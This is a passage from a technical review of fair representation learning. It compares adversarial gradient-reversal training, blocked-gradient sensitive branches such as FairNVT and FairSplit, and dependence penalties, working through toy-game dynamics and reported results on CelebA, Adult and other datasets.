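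For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the task label Y. The program computes V separately for Y = 0 and Y = 1 and adds the two values. The smile detector's rates differ by 10 percentage points among smiling people and 5 among the rest, so copying the head gives a total of 0.15. Knowing Y matters when the two differences have opposite signs, because the adversary must then copy the head for one label and reverse it for the other. Equal opportunity uses only one of the two terms.

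Edwards and Storkey's adversary uses the ordinary prediction loss, which Madras and colleagues criticise because it depends on group sizes. Suppose the representation is a single bit that equals 1 for 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0. V is 0.6 whatever the group sizes. With equal groups, reading the bit lowers the adversary's best prediction loss by 0.193. If group 1 is a tenth of the data, it lowers the loss by 0.073, so removing the same information improves the encoder's objective much less. Beutel and colleagues dealt with imbalance by giving the adversary equal numbers of men and women. This made results vary less between runs and narrowed the gaps more, but it also reduced accuracy more.

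On the Adult dataset, the adversary matched to a given fairness criterion tended to give the best accuracy when the gap on that criterion was small. Its advantage was uneven at larger gaps, which Madras and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

The transfer experiment by Madras and colleagues is better evidence for putting the adversary on the representation. They trained encoders on the medical records, froze them, and trained new heads with no fairness penalty to predict ten kinds of insurance claim. They measured the equalized odds gap between older and younger patients by adding the differences in the two error rates. Averaged over the ten tasks, the gap was 26.1 points for networks trained directly on the records and 15.8 points with LAFTR. It was 23.2 points with an encoder trained with a fairness loss on its original task, and 24.9 points with one whose adversary received predictions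 instead of representations. Madras and colleagues show that using a perfect adversary on predictions amounts to adding the gap itself to the loss. This constrains only the head trained with the encoder, so later heads can still use the sensitive attribute.

### Why the reversal sits at the trunk

Raff and Sylvester's warning that a network can learn S well and still output wrong predictions of it also affects where the gradient should be reversed. Their network has a shared trunk that splits into a target branch, which predicts Y, and an attribute branch, which predicts S. If only the attribute branch changed to give wrong predictions, the target branch could still use what the trunk had learned about S. Reversing the gradient where it enters the trunk prevents this, because the trunk can then raise the attribute branch's loss only by changing the representation that both branches share.

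The argument is sound, but the results are weaker evidence for it than they seem. On Adult, the network had a demographic parity gap of 0.00 points, an accuracy of 75.4%, and a perfect score on a test of whether similar people receive similar predictions. About three quarters of the people in Adult earn less than $50,000, so a network that predicted "low income" for everyone would score about the same. Raff and Sylvester chose the version from each run with the smallest gap and used accuracy only to break ties, a rule that favours constant predictions. This could also explain why the results barely changed for values of λ between 50 and 2,000.

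An adversary for one attribute can make a network rely more on another. In a test on hospital records, an ordinary network had demographic parity gaps of 4.2 points for race and 4.6 for gender. Reversing the adversary's gradient for race alone cut the race gap to 0.2 but raised the gender gap to 7.1, and reversing it for gender alone raised the race gap to 7.9. Reversing the gradients for both attributes reduced both gaps to about 0.3.

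### The objection from instability

The toy game also shows why the contest may never settle. Near x = 0 and y = 0, D is approximately −0.693 + xy/2, so apart from constants the two players are competing over

f(x, y) = xy.

The encoder lowers f by changing x, and the adversary raises it by changing y. The solution is (0, 0), where the groups coincide and the adversary has nothing to read. If both take a gradient step of size η at the same time,

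new x = x − ηy and new y = y + ηx.

Squaring and adding gives

(new x)² + (new y)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

With η = 0.1, each step multiplies the squared distance from the solution by 1.01. From (1, 1) the players move to (0.9, 1.1), and the squared distance rises from 2 to 2.02. After a thousand steps they are about 145 times as far from the solution as they began. Smaller steps slow the divergence, but *A Robust Framework for Analyzing Gradient-Based Dynamics in Bilinear Games* (2020) notes that the game diverges for every positive learning rate.

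The path spirals outward. While the adversary's weight y is positive, the encoder lowers x, the gap between the groups, past zero, so the groups swap sides. The adversary's weight then falls and turns negative, and the encoder pushes the groups back.

It helps if the encoder and adversary take turns. If the adversary responds to the encoder's new x, the first move is to (0.9, 1.09), where the squared distance from the solution is 1.998. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) proves that alternating steps remain bounded in this game but do not approach the solution. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) extends the comparison between simultaneous and alternating steps to players with many parameters, and notes that people training generative adversarial networks mostly alternate.

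A gradient reversal layer updates the encoder and the adversary simultaneously, in one pass. A simultaneous step is almost identical to an alternating one, but the small differences accumulate. Ganin and Lempitsky state that ordinary training with their layer converges to a saddle point, a solution that neither side can improve on alone. This is not true in general, and one counterexample is the game in which one player chooses x to minimize xy while the other chooses y to maximize it.

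*On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) proves that in a class of games like this one, when the players update in turn, the average of their first T positions approaches the solution with an error proportional to 1/T. But people normally use the encoder from a single point in training, and deep networks are not bilinear, so the guarantee doesn't extend to averaging their parameters.

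Adversarial training is also unstable in practice. In *Adversarial Representation Learning With Closed-Form Solvers*, Sadeghi, Wang and Boddeti (2021) ran ordinary adversarial training five times on German, a set of 1,000 credit records with age as S. The attacker's accuracy averaged 87.1%, against a baseline of 81%, with a standard deviation of 5.7 points between runs. A general-purpose optimiser for adversarial games did little better, at 86.8%. Raff and Sylvester could not reproduce Edwards and Storkey's published results at all, although they do not attribute this to instability.

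### Giving the encoder a different target

One remedy is to give the encoder and adversary different losses instead of having them compete over the same one. Roy and Boddeti train the adversary to predict S as usual, but train the encoder to make the adversary assign equal probability to every group, the same target as in *FairDisCo*'s confusion loss. The encoder's loss doesn't use the true value of S, so the encoder can also be trained on data from people whose S is unknown.

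The argument for a maximum-entropy target is clearest with three groups. Suppose the correct group is the first, and the adversary's probabilities are either (0.33, 0.17, 0.50) or (0.33, 0.33, 0.33). The prediction loss is the same in both cases because it depends only on the first number, but the first prediction still gives the third group a higher probability than the second. Only the maximum-entropy target distinguishes the two predictions.

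To study stability, Roy and Boddeti used a game with one weight each for the encoder, the adversary and the task head. With the task head's weight at zero, the ordinary contest circled the solution, while their version, which uses an entropy target, converged. This is consistent with a short calculation for very small steps, in which the ordinary contest leaves the sum of the squared encoder and adversary weights unchanged, whereas the entropy target shrinks both weights. However, every example in this game has the same input, so the representation could never have revealed S, and the game tests only the training procedure, not leakage.

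Roy and Boddeti's leakage results are mixed. On Adult, the attacker identified gender 65.5% of the time with their method and 67.7% with ordinary adversarial training, but always guessing "man" is right about 67% of the time. On German, the figures were 72.7% and 80.2%. They describe the German attribute as gender, but the scores they quote for earlier methods match those Sadeghi and colleagues list for age, which has a baseline of 81%. If the attribute was age, neither encoder leaked it measurably.

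The clearest improvement was on photographs of 38 people lit from five directions, with lighting as the sensitive attribute S. The attacker's accuracy at predicting the lighting fell from 57% to 40%, while accuracy at recognizing the people stayed at 89%.

### Computing the best adversary directly

Sadeghi and colleagues instead replace the adversary and the task head with kernel ridge regression, which can fit nonlinear patterns and whose best parameters follow from a formula. The encoder's loss then depends only on the encoder, so ordinary gradient descent can minimise it. This also removes the adversary's gradual training, during which an undertrained adversary has a higher loss than the best one and makes the encoder appear to hide S better than it does.

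The toy game shows why the spiral disappears. If S is coded as +1 or −1 and noise with a variance of 1 is added to the representation, the best linear regression explains a share x²/(x² + 1) of the variation in S, ignoring a small penalty on its weight. This share falls steadily to zero as x approaches zero from either side, so the encoder can reduce it by moving x toward zero, without an outdated adversary to make it overshoot.

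On German, this method brought the attacker down to 80.1%, just below the baseline, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. On CelebA, Sadeghi and colleagues found its results more stable than those of ordinary adversarial training when the task was to detect high cheekbones and S was smiling, two closely related labels. When the task was to detect smiling and S was gender, which were almost unrelated in their data, every adversarial method they tried hid gender without harming task performance. The method therefore seems to matter most when S and Y are closely related. Its main drawback is that computation grows with the cube of the batch size.

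Ferber, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differentiable Optimal Adversaries for Learning Fair Representations*, use a logistic regression adversary, which has no exact formula for its best weights. They train it fully and then differentiate through the result. The adversary's gradient is zero at its best weights and must stay zero when the representations shift slightly, which determines how those weights move. The encoder's gradient can therefore take the adversary's response into account. They report more stable training and better performance.

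Even a perfectly trained adversary can detect only the patterns its model class can represent. Logistic regression on the representation, for example, cannot detect the −1, 0, +1 pattern, however long it trains. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022), which proposes another way to stabilise adversarial training, warns that a stronger classifier may still recover what a weak adversary missed. In practice, attackers have recovered information that trained adversaries missed.

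### A proof of convergence, and its condition

*Provable Optimization for Adversarial Fair Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (Qi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) keeps a gradually trained adversary and proves that training converges. Contrastive learning needs no task labels and trains an encoder to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same image and different ones to other images. Qi and colleagues add an adversary that predicts S for the few images where S is known, and update the encoder and the adversary once per batch.

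The analysis measures progress by the encoder's loss against the best possible adversary. The number of steps needed to bring the gradient of this loss below a small value ε grows in proportion to 1/ε⁴, the same rate as for ordinary training of a deep network. The result guarantees that training reaches a point where the loss is nearly flat, but the representation at that point may still contain information about the sensitive attribute S.

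The proof assumes that, for any encoder, the adversary's gradient points towards the adversary's nearest optimum and grows with distance from it. The game xy fails this condition because, whenever x is not zero, the adversary can increase f without limit. The game meets the condition if we subtract ¼y², which penalises large weights. With simultaneous steps of 0.1, the squared distance from the solution then shrinks by about 4% a step on average instead of growing by 1%. Qi and colleagues cite a proof that the condition holds for very wide neural networks, but the adversaries used in practice are usually small.

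In one CelebA test, only 5% of the training images had gender labels, and the task was to predict which faces annotators had called attractive. Adding an adversary to contrastive training reduced the demographic parity gap from 44.5 to 36.5 points and accuracy from 80.5% to 80.0%.

### A typical set-up in 2026

Newer work still uses the reversal layer, with settings that address some of these problems. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) includes such an adversary among the methods it compares for outlining objects in images. The adversary is a three-layer network that takes the encoder's features, averaged over the image, as input. At each training step, dropout switches off a random 30% of its hidden units, which discourages it from memorising examples.

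The encoder and the adversary have separate optimisers, with learning rates of 0.0001 and 0.0005. The faster rate helps the adversary keep up as the representation changes. In the toy game with the ¼y² penalty, raising the adversary's step from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the squared distance shrink by about 20% a step instead of 4%. Without the penalty, the same change makes the squared distance grow by 5% a step instead of 1%, so a faster adversary helps only if something else, such as the penalty, stabilises training. Parikh and colleagues also raise λ from zero during training, which gives the adversary time to learn before its gradient affects the encoder much.

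This set-up did not reliably help. In one test, Parikh and colleagues deliberately shrank the outlines on half of the women's faces in the training data, then scored predictions by their overlap with the correct outlines. With ordinary training, overlap averaged 93.1%, with a gap of 5.5 points between men and women. The adversary lowered the average to 92.4% and widened the gap to 6.7 points. On images of skin lesions, it narrowed the gap between lighter and darker skin from 19.6 to 13.9 points, but average overlap fell from 81.7% to 80.3%. The faulty outlines may explain the first result, since removing gender from the representation does not correct them.

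## The case for a separate branch with a blocked gradient

Adversarial training tries to remove S from a representation without collecting it elsewhere. Supporters of a separate branch first train one part of the network to predict S as well as it can, so that the information collects in a known place. They then mask that part's output with noise or keep it from the task head. The branch learns from an ordinary prediction loss, so no part of the network is trained against another. Tang and colleagues object that adversarial methods can be unstable and often need several stages of training.

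The stop-gradient only keeps the task loss from changing the branch, so that information about S stays where the designer expects to suppress it.

### Giving the attribute somewhere to go

*FairSplit* states the idea most plainly: its sensitive coordinates give the attribute "a destination" outside the classifier's input. But information can be copied, so storing S in a separate branch helps only if something else in training pushes S out of the task embedding. Suppose s is +1 for one group and −1 for the other, and a network with two branches outputs the task embedding e_t = (s, 0) and the sensitive embedding e_s = (0, s). Both embeddings encode S perfectly, yet they are at right angles for every person, so a penalty on the cosine between them is zero.

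*FairSplit* does this in two ways. The first is a penalty on the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which compares two tables of similarities. One table records how similar each pair of examples is in the representation, and the other records whether they belong to the same group. HSIC is close to zero when the tables are unrelated. With a Gaussian measure of similarity, its true value is zero only when the representation and S are independent, so it can detect the −1, 0, +1 pattern that a comparison of averages misses.

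The second is the mask that divides the coordinates. For each coordinate j, *FairSplit* computes

b_j = V_S / (V_Y + V_S),

where V_Y is the variation of the coordinate among examples with the same task label and V_S is its variation among examples from the same sensitive group. If b_j is above one half, the classifier keeps the coordinate. A coordinate with V_Y = 1 and V_S = 3 scores 0.75 and stays, because it mostly follows the task label. With the two values swapped it scores 0.25 and moves to the sensitive part. Each coordinate can be in only one part, so moving it does take it away from the classifier. The score is relative, however. A coordinate that reveals S very clearly will stay if it reveals the task label slightly more clearly, and the HSIC penalty then has to clean it.

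*FairSplit* also has a theorem. Take a linear classifier with K outputs that reads d coordinates and has no weight larger than B. The distance between the average logits of any two groups is then at most

c × B × √(K × d) × √HSIC,

where c is no larger than √2 divided by the smallest group's share of the data. With two equal groups, K = 2, d = 100, B = 0.1 and an HSIC of 0.0001, the limit is 0.04. Keeping a quarter as many coordinates would halve it. The theorem limits average logits, and two groups with equal averages can still receive positive predictions at different rates. It also uses a linear version of HSIC, while training uses the Gaussian one.

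### FairNVT step by step

FairNVT starts from ViT-Base, a pretrained vision transformer that cuts an image into patches and combines information across them. Tang and colleagues freeze its parameters and attach two sets of adapters, task and sensitive, to 11 of its layers. In their smile detector, each task adapter reduces 768 numbers to 96 and expands them back to 768, and each sensitive adapter does the same with 48. Running the transformer with only the task adapters switched on gives the task embedding e_t, and running it with only the sensitive adapters gives e_s. Training adjusts 5.4 million parameters, about 6% as many as the transformer has, and more than half of them are in the two heads.

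The sensitive head reads the clean e_s and learns to predict S from it. On the way to the task head, e_s goes through two more steps. Clipping shortens any embedding whose length exceeds a limit C:

e_clip = e_s / max(1, ‖e_s‖ / C).

With C = 1, the embedding (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). The program then adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ × C to each coordinate, drawing fresh noise for every example during both training and use. Clipping matters because the sensitive head's loss favours embeddings that separate the groups widely, so without a limit, training could lengthen e_s until the noise was too small to hide it.

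Clipping and noise together set a firm limit on what an attacker can learn from the noised embedding. After clipping, two people's embeddings are at most 2C apart, and the noise along the line between them has a standard deviation of σ × C. An observer who sees a single noised embedding can therefore tell the two people apart with probability at most Φ(1/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two groups cannot be easier to tell apart than their two most distant members, so the same limit applies to the balanced accuracy of any attacker who reads only the noised embedding. This limit is 84% for σ = 1, 58% for σ = 5 and 54% for σ = 10, the three noise levels that Tang and colleagues searched over.

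This limit does not apply to e_t, which gets no noise. In its mathematical argument, the April 2026 version of FairNVT assumes that e_t is already independent of S, but achieving that independence is the hard part of the problem. It then claims that independence brings all three gaps to zero, which is true for demographic parity but not for equalized odds or equal opportunity, as the example of the one-bit representation showed.

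The last step joins e_t to the noised sensitive embedding to form the fused embedding, a vector of 1,536 numbers that the task head takes as input. A stop-gradient on this path keeps the task loss from changing the sensitive adapters. Tang and colleagues argue that what the network learns about the task should not interfere with the sensitive adapter.

Heavy noise may already remove much of the gradient that the stop-gradient would block. Suppose e_s is a single number, +1 or −1, that matches the task label exactly, and a linear head predicts the label from it. Without noise, the head's best weight is 1. With C = 1 and σ = 5, the noise has a variance of 25 and the best weight falls to 1/26, or about 0.04. The task loss's gradient with respect to e_s is the error multiplied by this weight, so it would be small even without a block. The stop-gradient should therefore matter most when the noise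 is light. Tang and colleagues did not test this, as none of their component tests removes the block.

### The four-part loss

The complete objective is

L = L_t + β₁L_s + β₂L_orth + β₃L_dp.

L_t and L_s are the usual prediction losses for the task label and for S, and the β values are weights. L_orth is the orthogonality loss. Its main part is the squared cosine, averaged over the n examples in a batch:

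(1/n) × Σ (e_t · e_s / (‖e_t‖ ‖e_s‖))².

The final version of the paper adds the HSIC between e_t and the sensitive labels to the loss. This term penalises S in the task embedding whatever the sensitive branch contains, so it closes the loophole in which e_t = (s, 0) and e_s = (0, s).

L_dp is the fairness loss. If p is the predicted probability of a positive label, then

L_dp = |average p in group 0 − average p in group 1|.

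L_dp compares average probabilities, so it can be zero even when the groups' decisions differ. If the two people in group 0 both get 0.6 and the two in group 1 get 0.9 and 0.3, both averages are 0.6. With a cut-off of 0.5, everyone in group 0 gets a positive prediction but only half of group 1 does. Tang and colleagues chose demographic parity over equalized odds because taking the task label into account would make training more complex and less stable.

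The paper doesn't specify whether the block covers the fairness loss L_dp as well as the task loss L_t. If the block covers only L_t, the fairness loss still passes through the same noise as the task loss, so its effect on the sensitive branch would probably also be small at high noise levels.

Strictly speaking, a stop-gradient also turns training into a game, because the sensitive branch no longer follows the gradient of the total loss. This game is much easier than an adversarial one. If one player moves x to minimise (x − 1)², and another moves y to minimise (y − x)² with x detached, x settles at 1 regardless of y, and y follows. When one player instead minimises xy and the other maximises it, each player's move changes what the other should do, so the players circle. FairNVT's cosine term makes each branch respond to the other, but both are trained to lower it.

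Training without an adversary still requires tuning. Tang and colleagues searched over the noise level, the clipping limit, the size of the adapters, the depth of the heads, the learning rate and the loss weights. One training run takes about three hours on a single A100 GPU.

### Results on faces and biographies

Tang and colleagues compared FairNVT with a plain model, with a task adapter and no fairness measures, and with three other methods for vision transformers. ViT-FSCL uses contrastive learning, FairViT masks parts of the transformer's attention, and FairVPT adds trainable prompts to the input. They describe none of the three as adversarial, so the image results cannot show whether a blocked branch does better than an adversary. They wrote their own version of FairVPT because it has no official code.

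The table gives averages over three runs from the April version. Three figures that differ in the final version are in brackets. All figures are percentages or percentage points, and each row shows the best of the three other methods on that measure.

| Task and sensitive attribute | Measure | Plain model | Best other method | FairNVT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, gender (CelebA) | Accuracy | 89.6 | 92.7 (FairViT) | 93.1 |
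| | Demographic parity gap | 16.9 | 13.9 (FairVPT) | 9.9 |
| | Equalized odds gap | 6.6 | 1.8 (FairVPT) | 1.5 (final: 2.5) |
| Big nose, age (CelebA) | Accuracy | 80.2 | 84.6 (FairViT) | 82.1 |
| | Demographic parity gap | 25.0 | 17.8 (FairVPT; final: 16.1) | 10.9 (final: 22.9) |
| | Equalized odds gap | 25.2 | 15.1 (FairVPT) | 1.9 |
| Wavy hair, gender (CelebA) | Accuracy | 84.4 | 86.4 (FairViT) | 84.7 |
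| | Demographic parity gap | 31.1 | 31.0 (ViT-FSCL) | 18.9 |
| | Equalized odds gap | 34.9 | 17.5 (FairVPT) | 6.3 |
| Gender, age (UTKFace) | Accuracy | 97.3 | 97.5 (FairViT) | 97.7 |
| | Demographic parity gap | 19.5 | 19.2 (ViT-FSCL) | 18.4 |
| | Equalized odds gap | 3.1 | 1.1 (ViT-FSCL, FairViT) | 1.5 |

FairNVT did best on smiling, where it improved both accuracy and demographic parity. On that task, attackers could identify gender from the plain model's embedding 98.7% of the time, but did little better than chance with FairNVT's. On wavy hair, FairNVT was 1.7 points less accurate than FairViT, but its demographic parity gap was half the size. No method changed the demographic parity gaps on UTKFace much. Predictions there are 97% accurate, so a gap of 18 or 19 points mostly reflects different shares of men and women in the two age groups.

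The big-nose result is the least secure. In the final version, which Tang and colleagues published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, FairNVT's demographic parity gap for this pair is 22.9 points, up from 10.9 in April. FairVPT's gap is 16.1 points, so FairNVT goes from clearly the best method to clearly worse than FairVPT. Differences between random starts cannot easily explain the change, since the April figure had a standard deviation of only 1.5 points. Other runs on the same pair in the final version have gaps of 12.3 to 15.8 points.

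The way Tang and colleagues chose their settings may explain this. The April version describes tuning every method for the highest task accuracy, with zero among the loss weights tried. In its tests on this pair, models without the fairness loss had gaps of 23.4 to 24.9 points, and models with it had gaps of about 13. Tuning only for accuracy could well lead to a small weight on the fairness loss and a gap near 23 points. If that happened, the method can still narrow the gap, but only when it is tuned to do so.

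The final version covers seven more pairs of CelebA attributes. FairNVT had the highest accuracy on five of them and the smallest demographic parity gap on three. Its clearest win was in predicting big noses with gender as S, where its gap was 8.1 points and the next best method's was 16.4. In predicting smiling with age as S, its parity gap was 5.8 points, compared with 1.7 for FairVPT.

The only direct comparison with an adversary is on text. For BIOS, the collection of biographies, Tang and colleagues replaced the vision transformer with BERT, a pretrained language model. In the April version, FairNVT predicted occupations with 80.6% accuracy and a demographic parity gap of 1.6 points, while BERT fine-tuned against an adversary reached 76.8% and 2.1 points. BERT without a fairness constraint reached only 72.8% accuracy, lower than every method with one, which suggests that it was poorly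 tuned. The parity gaps are also too close to show much about which method is fairer, and FairNVT differs from the adversarial model in its adapters, noise and fairness loss as well as its blocked gradient.

### An earlier block between two encoders

Blocking gradients between two branches predates FairNVT. In *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021) used it to address a different problem, which is that classifiers learn shortcuts. For example, a classifier may use gender to tell young faces from old ones because most of the young people in the training data are women. They wanted to improve accuracy on the exceptions without labels for the shortcut.

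Their network has an intrinsic encoder, for features that really define the class, and a bias encoder, for the shortcut. Each has its own linear classifier. Both classifiers read both embeddings, joined together, and both predict the task label. What separates them is the loss. The bias classifier trains with a version of the prediction loss that emphasises examples it already gets right, which makes it latch on to whatever is easiest to learn. The intrinsic classifier gives each example the weight

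W = bias classifier's loss / (bias classifier's loss + intrinsic classifier's loss).

For a young man, the losses might be 2.0 and 0.5, which gives a W of 0.8. For a typical young woman, they might be 0.1 and 0.5, which gives a W of 0.17. The intrinsic classifier therefore learns mostly from exceptions like the young man.

Each classifier takes both embeddings as input, so either loss could train the wrong encoder. Lee and colleagues prevent this by blocking the gradient from the intrinsic classifier's loss to the bias encoder and from the bias classifier's loss to the intrinsic encoder. FairNVT needs to block the gradient in only one direction, because its sensitive head doesn't take the task embedding as input.

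Blocking the gradient alone would still let the intrinsic classifier use the bias embedding. After 10,000 training steps, Lee and colleagues therefore begin to pair each image's intrinsic embedding with the bias embedding of another, randomly chosen image. The swapped embedding has little to do with the correct label, so the classifier learns to give it little weight. FairNVT's noise has a similar effect on its task head, but swapping leaves the bias embedding intact and in the classifier's input.

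The experiment used 19,200 face photographs, of which all but 96 showed young women or older men. On a test set of only young men and older women, an ordinary network classified age correctly 56.9% of the time and the full method 63.9%. With two encoders but no swapping, accuracy was 59.4%. That version adds the second encoder, the weights and both blocks together, so the experiment doesn't show what the blocks alone contribute.

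The face results also show how hard it is to collect an attribute in one branch without labels for it. On coloured digits, where each digit usually had its own colour, the bias classifier's output matched the colour 98% of the time. On faces, it matched gender only 49% of the time, which is about chance level. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that closely correlated attributes such as age and gender remain difficult to separate. FairNVT avoids this difficulty by training its sensitive head on labels for S.

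### Branches and adversaries together

One network can contain both a separate branch and an adversary. *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (Klein and Nabi, 2025) splits the encoder's output into a target embedding and a residual embedding and attaches two heads to each.

| | Reads the target embedding | Reads the residual embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary head | predicts the task label | predicts S |
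| Adversary | predicts S | predicts the task label |

The encoder is trained to improve the ordinary heads' predictions and to make the adversaries' predictions as uncertain as possible. Klein and Nabi discard the residual embedding after training. In Rashid and colleagues' X-ray model, an ordinary head and a reversed head for S send gradients to the same representation, and these can partly cancel out. In Klein and Nabi's model, the two heads take different embeddings as input, so the encoder can keep S in the residual embedding and remove it from the target embedding. However, the two branches share all but the last two layers, and the shared layers have to keep S for the residual embedding, so those last layers must remove it from the target embedding.

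In the main experiment, S was the identity of the person in a CelebA photograph, with 10,177 possibilities. An attacker using the target embedding named the right person 75.1% of the time without the adversarial loss and less than 1% of the time with it. Average accuracy on the other facial attributes fell from 91% to 90% when the adversarial loss was added. A standard attacker still succeeded 0.7% of the time, about seventy times the rate for random guessing.

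The adversary was clearly essential to this result, but the value of the extra branch is less clear. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes and 20 broader categories, Klein and Nabi tried to predict the category while hiding the class. With an ordinary entropy target, their split network reached 70% accuracy on the category, and the attacker reached 16% on the class. Roy and Boddeti's maximum-entropy method, which has no second branch, had scored 71% and 16%. The encoders differed, so the comparison is rough, but it shows no benefit from the branch.

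A new target, focal entropy, raised accuracy on the category to 82% while the attacker stayed at 16%. Focal entropy divides the possible values of S into a few that closely resemble the correct one and all the rest, then pushes the adversary's probabilities to be even within each group. This puts more pressure on the confusions that are hardest to produce. It also made training smoother. With ordinary entropy, accuracy had swung up and down repeatedly, so giving S its own branch had not removed the instability of adversarial training.

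Klein and Nabi also measured fairness on CelebA, Adult and UTKFace, with gender as S. Their method had the smallest equalized odds gap on all three datasets but never the smallest demographic parity gap. On CelebA, its demographic parity gap was 14 points, against 5 for the best competitor. They took the competitors' figures from another paper. Their method predicted smiling with 98% accuracy in this test, well above the 91% they report elsewhere with a different encoder.

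Other combinations use the adversary differently. *FairDRL-ST* (2025), a method for predicting how people travel, trains a generator to produce realistic sensitive attributes from the sensitive part of its representation, and a discriminator to distinguish them from real ones. This adversarial training helps the sensitive part capture S, while a separate penalty discourages S in the rest. FairREAD also combines an adversary with a separate demographic embedding. After removing demographic information from the X-ray's embedding, Gao and colleagues feed the patient's demographic attributes back into the model and set a separate decision threshold for each subgroup. The final classifier has access to S by design, because their goal is accurate and fair diagnosis, not secrecy.

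## The case that neither is needed

FairREAD aims for fair diagnoses but leaves S in the model. A simpler way to pursue that aim, without an adversary or a separate branch, is to add a weighted measure of unfairness to the task loss and train the whole network to reduce the sum. Cerrato and colleagues describe most methods for fair representations in this form, as a classification loss plus a fairness loss. An adversary is one way to compute the fairness loss, and a formula may do the same job more simply.

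A dependence penalty, which measures how strongly the representation depends on S, suits people who object to S being in the representation at all. People who object only to unequal decisions can use the fairness loss, which measures the gap between the groups' predictions.

### Dependence penalties

Moyer and colleagues (2018) work with the mutual information I(Z;S), the number of bits that the representation Z provides about S. The encoder sees only the input X, so everything Z reveals about S comes from X, and

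I(Z;S) = I(Z;X) − I(Z;X | S).

The last term is what Z adds about X for somebody who already knows S. A decoder that rebuilds X from Z and S together gives an estimate of this term that is never too high. If R is the decoder's reconstruction error in bits, and H(X | S) is the uncertainty about X that remains for somebody who knows S, then

I(Z;S) ≤ I(Z;X) + R − H(X | S).

H(X | S) depends only on the data, so training can lower the bound only by compressing Z or improving the reconstruction. Since the decoder already receives S, any information about S in Z adds to I(Z;X) without reducing R. Suppose X consists of two independent bits, one for gender and one for smiling, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. If S is gender, H(X | S) is 1 bit.

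| Contents of Z | I(Z;X) | R | Bound on I(Z;S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and smiling | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Smiling only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gender only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The bound is exact in all four cases. It is also zero for an empty representation, so the task loss is still necessary.

Mehrabi and colleagues say the result shows that adversarial training is unnecessary and sometimes counter-productive. The bound errs on the safe side because it can only overestimate how much of S remains, whereas an undertrained adversary underestimates it. But nobody knows H(X | S) for photographs, so a designer can see the bound fall without knowing how close it is to zero. The method also needs a decoder that can rebuild the input, which is a large addition to a model that only detects smiles.

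The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which *FairSplit* and the final version of FairNVT use, needs no decoder, but it does need a width, the distance over which two representations count as similar. In the earlier pattern, one group's representation is always 0 and the other's is −1 or +1 equally often. HSIC for this pattern is 0.044 with a Gaussian width of 1 and 0.000009 with a width of 10, almost five thousand times smaller, although S is just as easy to read from the representation. A penalty with a badly chosen width would hardly affect the encoder.

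Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Fair Learning*, avoid this choice by using distance covariance, which works with plain distances between people:

DC(Z, S) = E[|Z − Z′| × |S − S′|] − 2E[|Z − Z′| × |S − S″|] + E|Z − Z′| × E|S − S′|.

E is an average, and the primes mark other people drawn at random. The true value is zero only when Z and S are independent. For the −1, 0, +1 pattern with equal groups, the average distance is 0.75 between representations and 0.5 between group labels. The first term is 0.5, because people from different groups are always 1 apart in Z and pairs from the same group contribute nothing. The total is 0.5 − 0.75 + 0.375 = 0.125, so the penalty detects the pattern.

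Training has to estimate distance covariance from a batch, and the estimator that Shi and colleagues use is correct only on average. On four people with these values it gives 0, and on eight it gives 0.114. Distance covariance also depends on scale. An encoder that divides every output by ten cuts the penalty to a tenth without hiding any information, because a head with weights ten times as large makes the same predictions. This is why their guarantee for heads trained later covers only heads of limited complexity.

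Their full objective is

task loss + λ × DC(Z, S) − μ × DC(Z, Y),

where the last term rewards a representation that depends on the task label. For equalized odds, they compute the dependence on S separately among people with the same task label and combine the results. The weights in that combination are proportional to the fourth power of each label's share of the data. If a quarter of people have a positive label, roughly the share of high earners in Adult, the positive class gets 1/82 of the weight, or 1.2%. The penalty would then do little for equal opportunity, which concerns only that class.

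Shi and colleagues' method came first or second in 30 of 48 comparisons of accuracy and fairness on tabular data, text and images. The other methods included a version of Madras and colleagues' adversarial method. When Shi and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new head, most of the fairness gains remained. The results support the claim that an adversary is unnecessary, though a count of rankings doesn't show by how much one method beat another.

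*Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (Sinigaglia, Ceccon and colleagues, 2025) also does without an adversary. Its penalty compares each group's representations with a standard normal distribution, so every group moves towards a fixed target instead of towards another moving group. It uses the characteristic function, which for a symmetric distribution is the average of cos(tz) at a chosen frequency t. At t = 1, this is 1.00 for the group that is always 0, 0.54 for the group at −1 and +1, and 0.61 for the normal distribution. The squared differences from the target are 0.15 and 0.004, so the first group contributes most of the penalty. The two groups have the same value at some frequencies, so the program samples many values of t.

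### A penalty on the predictions

A fairness loss is computed from the model's outputs rather than its representation. For example, suppose a batch has four people, and the two in group 0 are smiling while the two in group 1 are not. If the predicted probabilities average 0.690 in group 0 and 0.310 in group 1, FairNVT's fairness loss is the difference between these averages, 0.381 before rounding the averages.

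Each person's fairness gradient is p(1 − p)/2 in group 0 and −p(1 − p)/2 in group 1. The task gradient is (p − y)/4, because the task loss averages over four people. Training moves each logit opposite to its gradient.

| Group and label | Logit | p | Task gradient | Fairness gradient | Total, weight 0.3 | Total, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, smiling | 2 | 0.881 | −0.030 | +0.052 | −0.014 | +0.023 |
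| 0, smiling | 0 | 0.500 | −0.125 | +0.125 | −0.088 | 0 |
| 1, not smiling | 0 | 0.500 | +0.125 | −0.125 | +0.088 | 0 |
| 1, not smiling | −2 | 0.119 | +0.030 | −0.052 | +0.014 | −0.023 |

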